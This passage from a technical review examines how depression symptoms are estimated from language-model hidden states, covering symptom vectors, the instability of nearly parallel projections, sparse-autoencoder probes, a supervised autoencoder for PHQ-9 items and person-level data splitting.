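They called this semantic projection and compared its scores with human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a property. The median correlation was 0.47, and the correlations ranged from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender. When they used only one end of each scale, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", the median fell to 0.06.

One likely reason is that vectors from the same model share a large component. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged GPT-2 XL's hidden states over fantasy stories, science fiction and sports stories, and looked up the words closest to each average. All three lists were the same: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the average for general text, the fantasy list began with "enchanted",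 "mystical" and "magical".

Subtracting the average hidden state of neutral texts can make symptom directions easier to tell apart. Suppose texts about sleep have the average hidden state (10, 2, 1) and texts about appetite have (10, 1, 2). These vectors are only about 8 degrees apart because both have the same large first component. If neutral texts average (10, 1, 1), subtracting that from each vector leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles.

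A direction's meaning depends on which texts researchers subtract. Subtracting cheerful texts from depressive ones gives a direction that probably responds to any negative mood, while subtracting neutral texts may give one that responds to any strong emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built directions for 171 emotions and subtracted the average over all the emotions from each one. They also removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral texts differ. *From Stories to Features* (2026) pairs stories about each of 1,036 concepts with stories about its opposite.

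*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines how five language models represent the contrast between sentences that express depression and sentences that express the opposite. It compares the 20 main directions for this contrast with those for positive versus negative sentiment and those for political leaning, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets). The overlap was 0.22 to 0.33 with sentiment, depending on the model, and 0.04 to 0.18 with political leaning. A direction built from depressive and cheerful texts is therefore likely to include some general sentiment.

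A single direction also leaves out much of the variation between texts. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues kept 20 directions instead of one, they preserved 13 percentage points more of the squared length of the depression hidden states, but some of that variation may reflect topic or wording. They also tested how well the directions predicted which side of a contrast a text belonged to, in 30 comparisons covering depression, sentiment and political stance. One direction derived from the difference between the two sides' averages predicted this better than 20 directions in 25 of the comparisons.

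### Symptom vectors from clinical instruments

Zhu and colleagues applied semantic projection to depression without using patients or severity scores. They took 51 excerpts from six sources, with 16 from the HAM-D, 12 from the MADRS, nine from the PHQ-9, three each from the DSM-5 and the ICD-10 (the World Health Organization's classification of diseases), and eight from PROCEED, a list of outcomes that matter to patients. One psychiatrist sorted the excerpts into three groups, and a second reviewed the groupings. The mood group, which includes guilt and poor concentration, had 19 excerpts. The somatic group, which covers sleep, appetite, energy and movement, had 24, and the suicidality group had eight.

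In a pilot experiment, the hidden states for PROCEED were separate from those for all other sources, regardless of symptom. PROCEED consists of bullet-point lists, and the hidden states reflected that format. To keep format, pronouns and style from being mistaken for symptoms, Zhu and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4, rewrite every excerpt as a description of a third person, then checked and corrected the results. They did the same with the texts for later tests.

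Anyone who wants to apply the vectors to a patient's own words would therefore have to rewrite those too, or show that first-person text gives the same results. It may not, because a direction can depend on who is suffering as well as on the kind of suffering. Tagliabue (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, built a pain direction by taking the average hidden state of sentences about pain and subtracting that of control sentences, such as ones about fear or neutral situations. The direction responded to harm aimed at the language model but not to suffering in the user, while directions for fear and negative emotion did the opposite.

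Rewriting also left large differences in length. One PHQ-9 excerpt reads "They feel tired or have little energy", while some PROCEED excerpts run to more than a hundred words. Zhu and colleagues describe each symptom vector as an average over all the tokens in a group, so the long PROCEED excerpts influence the mood vector most.

To choose a layer, the researchers calculated the distance between every pair of excerpts and applied PERMANOVA, a test of whether groups differ when only distances are available. Its main statistic is

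pseudo-F = [B / (g − 1)] / [W / (n − g)]

where B and W are the sums of squares between and within groups, g is the number of groups (3) and n the number of excerpts (51). A large value means that the groups lie far apart compared with the spread inside them. The researchers shuffled the group labels 9,999 times to see how often chance gave a value as large.

Pseudo-F can also be high because one group is more spread out than the others. They therefore ran a second test, PERMDISP, and considered only layers where the spread did not differ significantly between groups. Among these, layer 21 had the highest pseudo-F, 6.91, measured with Euclidean distance between average hidden states. By the formula above, group membership accounts for about 22% of the variation between excerpts at that layer.

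Two other distance measures also peaked at layer 21, but all three used hidden states at their original length. When the researchers scaled every hidden state to length 1, all three peaked at layer 35. Cosine distance, which ignores length, peaked at layer 36 or 40. The choice of layer 21 therefore depends partly on how one measures distance.

The 51 excerpts are also less independent than the test assumes, because the DSM-5, the ICD-10 and the PHQ-9 list many symptoms in nearly the same words. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) compared 702 questionnaire items and definitions using two much simpler text-embedding models, which also grouped the items by condition or trait. Wording alone should therefore produce some separation between symptom groups.

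### Projecting onto three directions at once

Zhu and colleagues did not subtract a contrasting average from each symptom vector, because symptoms such as poor sleep have no natural opposite in the way that "small" is the opposite of "big". Instead, they projected each new text onto all three vectors together:

β = G⁺Vc

Here c is the text's average hidden state at layer 21, and V is a matrix whose three rows are the mood, somatic and suicidality vectors. G = VVᵀ is the three-by-three matrix of their inner products, and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the inverse that exists for every matrix. The result β contains one coefficient for each symptom group.

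This is least squares. Suppose we want to rebuild c as closely as possible from the three vectors by choosing the coefficients that minimise

|c − β₁v₁ − β₂v₂ − β₃v₃|²

At the minimum, the remaining error c − Vᵀβ is at right angles to all three vectors, so V(c − Vᵀβ) = 0. Rearranging gives Gβ = Vc, so β = G⁻¹Vc. This is the same calculation as a regression with three predictors and no constant, with the 5,376 numbers of the hidden state as the observations. Each coefficient depends only on the part of its symptom vector that is at right angles to the other two.

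Because the three symptom vectors are very similar, the joint fit roughly contrasts each symptom with the other two, and never with the absence of symptoms. A high somatic coefficient means that a text resembles the somatic excerpts more than those for the other two symptoms. Zhu and colleagues consider the coefficients meaningless for text that is not depressive.

The formula also makes success on the original 51 excerpts almost certain. If c is the mood vector itself, the best fit is (1, 0, 0). The coefficients of the mood excerpts must also average to (1, 0, 0) when weighted as they were in building the vector. Each of the other groups matches its own vector in the same way, and this would be true even if someone had assigned the excerpts to groups at random. The researchers call this a consistency check and rely on new texts to test the vectors.

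### Why nearly parallel vectors give unstable coefficients

Take two vectors of two numbers each, v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.95, 0.31), which are 18 degrees apart. A text whose hidden state is exactly (1, 0) has the coefficients (1, 0). Now add (0, 0.1) to the hidden state, a change of 10%. The new coefficients must satisfy

β₁ + 0.95β₂ = 1
0.31β₂ = 0.1

so β₂ is about 0.32 and β₁ about 0.69. Only v₂ has anything in its second position, so the fit needs a good deal of v₂ to supply the extra 0.1, and then has to reduce v₁ to compensate. A text that seemed to be purely about the first symptom now appears to be about one-third the second.

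The condition number of G, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, measures how severe this problem can become. It equals 1 when the vectors are equally long and at right angles, and is about 40 in the example. Zhu and colleagues report a condition number of 14,611.6 for their three vectors. If those vectors were equally long and the angle between each pair were the same, that angle would be 1.2 degrees.

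For a change in the hidden state itself, the worst-case magnification is the square root of the condition number, which is about 6 in the example and 121 for the symptom vectors. With the symptom vectors, a 1% change in a hidden state could therefore change the coefficients by more than their own size. Random noise will rarely do this, because most of it points in directions that the three vectors do not cover. A consistent difference in style between two kinds of text could do it much more easily.

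The pseudoinverse does not solve this problem, although Zhu and colleagues present it as the solution and describe the resulting axes as stable. G has a finite condition number, so it is invertible, and the pseudoinverse of an invertible matrix is its ordinary inverse. G⁺ therefore equals G⁻¹, and the instability remains. The pseudoinverse would make a difference only if the software treated the smallest eigenvalue as zero. By default, common software does this when an eigenvalue is around 10¹⁵ times smaller than the largest, and here the smallest is under 15,000 times smaller.

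The researchers also call the coefficients "decorrelated". The fit separates the contributions of overlapping vectors, but the coefficients can still be correlated across texts. When vectors are nearly parallel, an error that raises one coefficient usually lowers another, as in the example.

A ridge penalty, which replaces G⁺ with (G + αI)⁻¹, would reduce the instability. Subtracting the average of neutral texts from the symptom vectors and from each new text would also help, because it removes much of what the vectors have in common. Researchers could also rebuild the vectors leaving out one clinical source at a time and report how much the coefficients change. This check would be especially useful because there are only eight suicidality excerpts.

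### Results on new texts

For the main test, Zhu and colleagues collected 423 excerpts, 141 for each symptom group. They came from William Styron's memoir of depression, *Darkness Visible*, from the textbook *Handbook of Depression*, and from Reddit posts that a psychologist had labelled by symptom. The table lists the median coefficients and the sources of the texts.

| Symptom group | Mood coefficient | Somatic coefficient | Suicidality coefficient | From books | From Reddit |
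|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 141 | 0 |
| Somatic | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 53 | 88 |
| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 | 35 | 106 |

The mood excerpts have the highest median coefficient on the mood axis, the somatic excerpts on the somatic axis, and the suicidality excerpts on the suicidality axis. The researchers report this result as agreement with clinicians, and it shows that the vectors carry some information about new texts.

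Reading across the rows is much less useful, because all three groups have their highest median on the suicidality axis. The mood excerpts have a slightly negative median on the mood axis. A clinician who picked the largest of a patient's three coefficients would usually mistake a text about low mood for one about suicide. Comparing patients on the suicidality axis alone would also produce many errors, since a quarter of the somatic excerpts scored 1.28 or more on it and a quarter of the suicidality excerpts scored 0.95 or less.

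The medians in each row add up to about 1 (0.99, 1.01 and 1.00), as expected if all hidden states share a large common component. Every text and all three symptom vectors would contain that component, so the fit could reproduce it only if the coefficients sum to about 1. The coefficients would then behave like shares of a fixed total, except that some can be negative, so a person whose symptoms all got worse could not score higher on all three axes.

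The rankings might also reflect where the texts came from. Every mood excerpt comes from a book, and 108 of the 141 come from the textbook, whereas 62% of the somatic excerpts and 75% of the suicidality excerpts come from Reddit. The mood axis might therefore separate edited prose from Reddit posts. Rewriting removed first-person pronouns and grammar mistakes, but a textbook sentence such as "They exhibit cognitive deficits and biased processing of emotional material" still reads very differently from a Reddit post.

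The imbalance arose because the researchers kept every book excerpt and used Reddit only to bring the smaller groups up to 141. They could check its effect by comparing the three groups within the books alone, or by adding Reddit posts about mood. The difference between somatic and suicidality excerpts is harder to explain by source, since both groups come mostly from Reddit.

### One direction for depressive text

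Because the three coefficients are meant only for depressive text, Zhu and colleagues also built a single direction to identify such text. They averaged the three symptom vectors and subtracted the average hidden state of nine positive excerpts, including classical Chinese poetry, Tolstoy and the US Constitution. They scored each text by the cosine similarity between its average hidden state and this direction.

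To test the score, the researchers compared the 423 depressive excerpts with 423 descriptions of happy moments from HappyDB, a crowdsourced collection. The AUC was 0.789, meaning that a randomly drawn depressive excerpt outscored a randomly drawn happy one 79% of the time. But the median cosine was 0.229 for the depressive excerpts and 0.218 for the happy moments, and the researchers say the score cannot reliably classify single excerpts. The highest-scoring happy moment was "Their sore throat cleared up".

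Telling depressive texts from happy ones is also an easy test, and it does not show whether the direction can distinguish depression from grief, anger, physical illness or even neutral text. The two sets differ in genre too, since the depressive texts are book passages and Reddit posts and the happy ones are short answers about a good event.

The words alone might be enough for a similar result. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) also computed directions as differences between averages, but used fixed word vectors, without a language model or word order. These directions separated sentences about pain from matched controls (AUC 0.85 to 0.88) and detected twelve emotions in stories that never named them (AUC 0.84 to 0.88). These figures come from different texts, so they do not show that word vectors would beat Gemma on the depressive excerpts. Zhu and colleagues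 did not report a word-vector baseline, so it is unclear how much the 27-billion-parameter model adds.

### Symptom topic and symptom severity

The symptom vectors encode which symptom a text discusses, but nothing in their construction ties them to its severity. Zhu and colleagues removed the severity ratings when they rewrote the clinical texts. For example, they replaced the HAM-D item on waking too early, which had a scale from "absent" to "frequent", with a statement that the person wakes early and cannot fall asleep again.

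Other excerpts each cover a range of severity. The HAM-D excerpt on suicidality runs from feeling that life is not worth living to attempting suicide, and averaging its tokens blends these levels. "I sleep badly now and then" and "I haven't slept more than two hours a night for weeks" are both about sleep, and there is no reason to expect the method to give the second a higher somatic coefficient. Even "I no longer think about suicide" might score high on the suicidality axis, because it is about suicide. None of the groups of test texts consists of denials, so the study does not show whether this happens.

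The human labels in the test were also symptom categories, so the study shows that the coefficients can predict a text's topic to some extent, but it does not test whether they predict anyone's depression score. The researchers list calibration to a severity scale as future work. They acknowledge that they merged nine symptoms into three groups, tested only one model, and may have introduced bias by having another model rewrite the texts. In their view, the most important limitation is that agreement with clinicians' labels does not establish clinical validity, since they did not compare the coefficients with diagnoses, responses to treatment or changes over time.

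To build a direction for severity, researchers could contrast texts about the same symptom at different levels, such as sleeping slightly less than usual and sleeping two hours a night. They could then test the direction by changing only a number in a sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues did this for emotions with the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the emotion scores changed as X went from a safe dose to a dangerous one. A similar test for depression could vary X in "I slept X hours a night last week".

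If some human scores are available, researchers can combine them with the example texts. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, tested this on ratings like those Grand and colleagues collected. They measured how often each method ordered two words as the human raters did, where guessing gives about 50%. With GloVe vectors, directions from example words alone reached 64%. Directions from ratings alone reached 54%, because there were too few ratings to determine the direction well. Using both reached 80%.

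The ratings helped most where the example words had worked badly, raising accuracy by 27 percentage points for the fifth of cases with the weakest example-based directions and by less than 2 points for the fifth with the strongest. They also put the predictions on the same scale as the human ratings, which the example words alone usually failed to do even after a regression to convert the units. For depression, a few dozen PHQ-9 totals might turn a direction about sleep or mood into an estimate in scale points, but checking the estimate's accuracy requires PHQ-9 totals from other people.

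## Sparse probes and sparse autoencoders

To build a symptom direction, researchers must first choose a symptom and texts that illustrate it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from general text without labels. Researchers can then use human scores to pick the few that best predict depression and fit a sparse probe to them. This could give clinicians a short list of named features to inspect, but the probe is often less accurate than a regression on the whole hidden state, and the names can be wrong.

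### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE's encoder turns a hidden state h into feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them. Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use a common design in which the activation of feature i is

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

The vector eᵢ and the constant cᵢ are learned in training. If the sum is negative, the feature is inactive. The decoder computes

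ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

where dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i and F is the number of features. Training minimises the average over many hidden states of

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + … + f_F|d_F|)

The squared distance measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the hidden state. The rest of the loss penalizes active features, with a strength λ that the researcher sets. Without the lengths |dᵢ|, training could lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every dᵢ, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

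Suppose an SAE has three unit-length directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state is (3, 4). The activations (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both reconstruct it exactly. The penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the second, which uses a single feature. If many texts about sleepless nights produce hidden states along (0.6, 0.8), the SAE will tend to learn one feature for them.

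The penalty also makes activations too small. In the example, with λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest at an activation of 4.8 instead of 5. *Position* (2025) describes another design that has no penalty and instead keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero.

An SAE's list of active features can be long even though it is sparse. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) used an SAE for Gemma-2-9B with 16,384 features, of which 408 are active for an average token. Training an SAE also takes a lot of text. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. Most probing studies therefore download trained SAEs, such as those in Google's Gemma Scope collection.

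### From features to a sparse probe

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple method for yes-or-no labels. To apply it to depression, a researcher would compute each feature's average activation among people with a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more and among people below 10, then rank the features by the absolute difference between the two averages. The researcher would keep the top k features and fit a logistic regression to them with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Unlike the ridge penalty, this penalty can set some weights to exactly zero, so the probe may use fewer than k features. To predict the score itself, the researcher could rank features by their correlation with it and fit a penalised linear regression.

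Ranking features by the difference between group averages favours those with large activations. Suppose one feature averages 50 in the depressed group and 48 in the other, with a standard deviation of 20. A second feature averages 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first has the larger difference, but the second separates the groups far better. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out this weakness but kept the simple ranking because they used 1,024 features, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found that correcting for scale helps only with fewer than 32. A list short enough for a clinician to read would be in that range, so depression researchers should make the correction.

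With so many features to choose from, some will look useful by chance. If none of 16,384 features were related to depression, about 820 would still differ between the groups at the 5% significance level. Researchers therefore must select features using only the training participants and repeat the selection in every round of cross-validation.

SAE probes also need a way to turn token-level activations into a prediction about a person. Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token, whereas Ghanadian and colleagues took each feature's highest activation in a post. Averaging the hidden states before applying the SAE can give a very different result from applying it to each token. For example, if a feature's activation is max(0, x − 2), and x is 6, 0, 0 and 0 for four tokens, applying the SAE to each token gives activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0. Averaging first gives x = 1.5 and an activation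 of zero, so the strong activation on the first token is lost.

An SAE trained on single tokens may also work poorly on averaged hidden states because its training data contained none. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an SAE trained on hidden states averaged over a whole conversation turn. In 77% of comparisons, a language model judged that this SAE's features described a turn more completely than those of a token-level SAE. But they were less accurate for picking the right turn out of ten (74% against 95%), probably because token-level features often respond to specific phrases. A turn-level SAE might suit depression scores, which concern a person's general state, though the experiment did not test this.

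### Named features and misleading labels

*Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* presents SAEs as a way to make language models in medicine easier to understand. If a sparse probe gave a patient a high score because of three features labelled "waking early", "feeling worthless" and "mentions of a therapist", a clinician could accept the first two and object that the third reflects treatment rather than severity. The clinician could not make this kind of objection to a ridge probe on several thousand unnamed numbers.

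Another language model usually writes the labels, which are short descriptions based on texts that strongly activate each feature. For example, the website Neuronpedia lists a GPT-2 feature that two OpenAI models described as responding to terms related to mental health disorders. A probe that used this feature might give a high score to a psychology student's essay and a low one to a depressed person who never mentions a diagnosis.

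A label can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly (AUC 0.989) but was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Other labels were accurate and showed that the feature had little to do with the task. One feature separated ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82 because it responded to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop.

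Clinicians should test a feature's label before relying on it. For a feature labelled "trouble sleeping", they could write sentences in which the person sleeps well, a friend sleeps badly, or a nurse describes working nights, and check which sentences activate the feature.

The list may also change if researchers retrain the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) applied SAEs to a model of electronic health records and found that only 21% of features reappeared when training used a different random seed. It recommends treating individual features as illustrations. The figure may differ for language models, but a clinician would want to know whether a second SAE gives the same explanation for the same patient.

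Researchers can also get a list of named features without an SAE. In *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, a language model rates each interview on features the researchers defined beforehand, such as depressed mood and sleep disturbance, and a linear regression combines the ratings. The researchers know what each feature is meant to measure, but they still have to check the ratings, and the method cannot find features they did not think of.

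### Testing SAE probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features make probes more accurate. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page or a tweet expresses happiness. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments with Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, they trained five kinds of probe on the hidden states themselves: logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

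If a researcher tries many SAEs and reports the best test result, SAE probes will sometimes beat the other methods by luck. To prevent this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the highest validation AUC for each task and only then measured its AUC on the test data. They did this once with the five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added.

In standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC, so on those 14 tasks the ordinary method would have done slightly better on average.

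The researchers had expected SAEs to be more useful when the data were poor, because a probe that starts from meaningful features should have less to learn. They tested SAEs on four kinds of poor data.

| Condition | What they changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
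| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Different test texts | Eight tasks with translated or otherwise altered texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

For the last two conditions, they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data would not have resembled the test data.

All four conditions are common in depression research. Studies often have a few hundred participants, most people in a general sample score below 10, some questionnaire answers contradict what the person wrote, and a clinic's patients may write differently from volunteers recruited online.

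One of the translated tasks shows why SAE probes can fail on new texts. The task was to detect the phrase "living room". One feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A feature for hopelessness might similarly miss people who express it in slang or a different dialect. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing features whose labels seemed irrelevant. In two tasks this raised the AUC on the altered texts by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the change in texts had lowered it.

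Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that weak comparisons explain part of the advantage that some earlier studies reported for SAE probes. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's maximum over all tokens, but the ordinary probes were still limited to the last token. Once the researchers added ordinary probes that learned how much weight to give each token, the share fell to 8.7%.

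In the same study, probes also worked better when the SAE had more active features per token and when k was larger. Both changes make the probe harder to inspect, so researchers have to give up some accuracy to get a short list of features.

SAE features helped the researchers find errors in a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One feature often contradicted the label, and 25% of the labels were wrong, judging by a majority vote of three language models. In a depression study, a similar feature might flag people whose writing and questionnaire answers disagree. But logistic regression on the hidden states found the same kind of errors in the grammar dataset. The remaining advantage of an SAE is that it splits a prediction into several parts, while an ordinary probe gives only one direction.

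These tasks differ from predicting depression severity because all are yes-or-no questions and most concern the text rather than its writer. The study of health records did include a continuous outcome, the length of a hospital stay, which the model's ordinary vectors predicted better than SAE features did. SAE features were better at predicting death, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers used only information from before a cut-off. The AUCs for SAE features and ordinary vectors were then 0.871 and 0.880 in one database, 0.836 and 0.914 in another, and 0.697 and 0.800 in a third.

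### Newer results

SAE designs have improved since 2025, but the gains on these tasks are small. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beats older SAEs clearly on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but only marginally on the 113 tasks. These comparisons are with other SAEs, so they do not show an advantage over ordinary probes.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares probes on SAE features with linear probes on hidden states across eight datasets. Both averaged 92.21% accuracy. A related method, which searches for the best sparse list for each text instead of computing it with an encoder, averaged 92.38%. It beat the linear probe on six of the eight datasets, but an average gain of 0.17 percentage points would hardly matter to a clinic.

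The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) compares the favourable and unfavourable studies. It agrees that the choice of baseline matters, and notes that some favourable results for Gemma come from comparisons with the last token's hidden state. However, the studies also differ in their models, data and classifiers, so weak baselines may not explain the whole disagreement.

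None of this is a reason to expect more accurate depression scores from SAE features. *Position* argues instead for using SAEs to discover concepts that researchers did not know to look for. In a depression study, this could mean finding an unexpected pattern in one group of participants and testing it in another.

A sparse probe may not need an SAE. Researchers turned to SAEs partly because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. But *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons respond to unrelated things. If both papers are right, researchers could rank neurons by the same recipe without training or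 downloading a second network. They would still have to check the descriptions, and a neuron that is easy to describe may not predict depression scores.

### A supervised autoencoder for PHQ-9 items

Onysk and Huys trained their supervised SAE on one vector h per person, the average of that person's hidden states. The network computes

f = max(0, W(h − b))
ĥ = Wᵀf + b
q = Vf + c

where f is the list of feature activations, ĥ is the rebuilt vector, and q contains the nine predicted PHQ-9 item scores. The encoder and decoder share the matrix W. With y for the standardised actual item scores, the loss for one person is

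|h − ĥ|² + λΣᵢfᵢ + Σⱼ(qⱼ − yⱼ)² + (1/9)(Σⱼqⱼ − Σⱼyⱼ)²

As in an ordinary SAE, the loss includes the reconstruction error and a penalty on active features, but it also includes the squared errors for the nine items and for their sum. The error for the sum penalises mistakes that all go in the same direction. If every item is 0.5 too low, the squared item errors add up to 2.25 and the error for the sum adds another 2.25. If four items are 0.5 too low, four are 0.5 too high and one is exact, the squared item errors add up to 2 and the error for the sum is zero.

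Onysk and Huys split their 706 participants into about 494 for training, 106 for validation and 106 for testing. Gemma-2-9B gave the best results at layer 41 of 42, where predicted and actual item scores in the test set had correlations of about 0.6 and higher. With 106 people, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.6 is roughly 0.46 to 0.71. Onysk and Huys chose the settings for each layer on the validation data but do not say which data they used to choose the layer. If they compared layers on the test data, the reported correlations are probably a little too high.

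The network is very large for this amount of data. Gemma-2-9B's hidden states have 3,584 numbers, and Onysk and Huys tried SAEs with one, two and four times as many features, which is 7 to 29 features per training participant. The matrix W alone contains 13 to 51 million numbers. An ordinary SAE is just as large, but it learns from hundreds of millions of tokens instead of 494 averages.

Sparsity does not necessarily prevent overfitting here. With more features than people, the sparsest way to rebuild the training vectors would be to give each person a feature that is active only for them. The shared matrix makes this hard to do exactly, because a feature that matches one person's vector will also respond to similar vectors. The test correlations show that the network learned something that applies to new people, but not that its features represent symptoms.

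It is also unclear whether the SAE predicts better than ridge regression would, because Onysk and Huys did not fit a ridge probe to the same data. Their earlier ridge probe reached correlations of 0.40 to 0.69, but with a different model, different participants and a different questionnaire. They also always used some sparsity penalty, with λ set to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, so we cannot tell from their results what the penalty contributes. To find out, they could fit a ridge regression and an autoencoder with λ = 0 to the same 494 people, choose all settings on the validation data, and compare both with the sparse autoencoder on the test participants.

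The SAE can do two things that ridge regression cannot. A feature can stay at zero until a symptom is clearly present, while a ridge probe changes its prediction by the same amount at every level. The decoder also turns a change in the features back into a change in the hidden state, which Onysk and Huys used for steering. But they did not name or describe individual features, so the study does not give clinicians a list to inspect.

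Researchers who want such a list could apply an existing SAE trained on general text and use the participants' scores only to select features and fit their weights. They could also link particular features to symptoms during SAE training. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) links features to words and their roles in a sentence by adding a term to the loss, and the resulting features matched these concepts well. For depression, the concepts could be the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, but someone would have to label which symptoms each text describes.

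### Searching for mental-health features

Some researchers have searched SAE features for mental-health concepts without predicting anyone's score. An early example is *pSAE-chiatry*, a single-author 2024 study that used psychiatric expertise to identify relevant features across the layers of Gemma-2-2B. It found 29 features related to suicide and 42 related to sadness, but none for mania or paranoia. One suicide feature was more active for prompts about suicide than for prompts about homicide, so it did not simply respond to death or violence.

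The author saw the missing features as a possible gap in the model's ability to handle these symptoms. But an SAE can lack a separate feature for a concept even when the hidden states contain information about it, and a search can miss features that exist. A linear probe trained to separate descriptions of mania from other texts would be a better test. Gemma-2-2B is also a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

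Ghanadian and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, to detect suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts. They trained one version on real posts and the other on real posts plus ChatGPT-written posts about topics that were rare in the real data. They then used SAEs with 4,096 features to examine the last layer's hidden states.

To measure how distinctly a model represents a topic, they calculated the cosine distance between the average feature activations for posts on that topic and those for unrelated Reddit posts. This distance is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

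| Topic | Trained on real posts | Trained on real and ChatGPT posts |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship problems | 0.178 | 0.513 |
| Financial crisis | 0.213 | 0.524 |
| Anxiety | 0.049 | 0.268 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 |

The distance increased for 11 of the 13 topics. Ghanadian and colleagues conclude that the added posts gave the model clearer representations of these risk factors. However, the test posts on each topic were synthetic, while the unrelated posts came from real Reddit users. The model trained on ChatGPT's posts may therefore have become better at telling synthetic text from real text. Comparing synthetic posts on one topic with synthetic posts on other topics would help distinguish the two explanations.

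They also assigned each feature to the topic on which its average activation was highest. Even a feature that is almost equally active on all topics is assigned to one, so the features counted for a topic may not be specific to it. The researchers did not test whether changing features would change the models' decisions, and they list this as future work.

Anthropic, one of the companies that developed SAEs for language models, has shifted away from trying to explain whole networks by breaking them into interpretable components (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It is moving towards research likely to help with AI safety within 18 months, including monitoring that inspects hidden states directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, presents a method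 in which one language model describes a hidden state in words and another rebuilds the hidden state from the description. A clinician could read such a description more easily than a list of features. But training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the hidden state, and these can still be wrong about the patient.

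## Checking predictions against held-out human scores

Researchers judge a probe by its predictions for people whose data weren't used to build it. Common mistakes in this procedure can make a probe look accurate even if it has learned nothing about depression.

### Splitting by person

All of a person's passages have to go in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise the probe can predict scores well by recognising the person.

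*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed does not separate the two groups, so a model tested on new people would be right about half the time. But if each person is measured ten times, and the model is trained on nine of those measurements and tested on the tenth, it can learn that whoever walks at 0.4 is healthy and reach 100% accuracy. In a depression study, a mention of night shifts or a daughter's name could also identify a participant.

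Saeb and colleagues also reviewed studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors. Almost half had split the data by record instead of by person.

Yeh, Sun and colleagues measured how much this matters for audio from DAIC-WOZ in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026). They cut the 189 interviews into 6,545 segments, set aside 38 participants, and used half of those participants' segments as the test set. They trained one version of each model on 5,117 segments from the other 151 participants. For a second version, they replaced 714 of these with the remaining segments from the 38 test participants. Both versions therefore had the same test set and the same amount of training data.

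| Speech model | Accuracy with no test participants in training | Accuracy with test participants in training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, speech model unchanged | 54.1% | 76.8% |
| Linear classifier, speech model fine-tuned | 58.7% | 97.7% |

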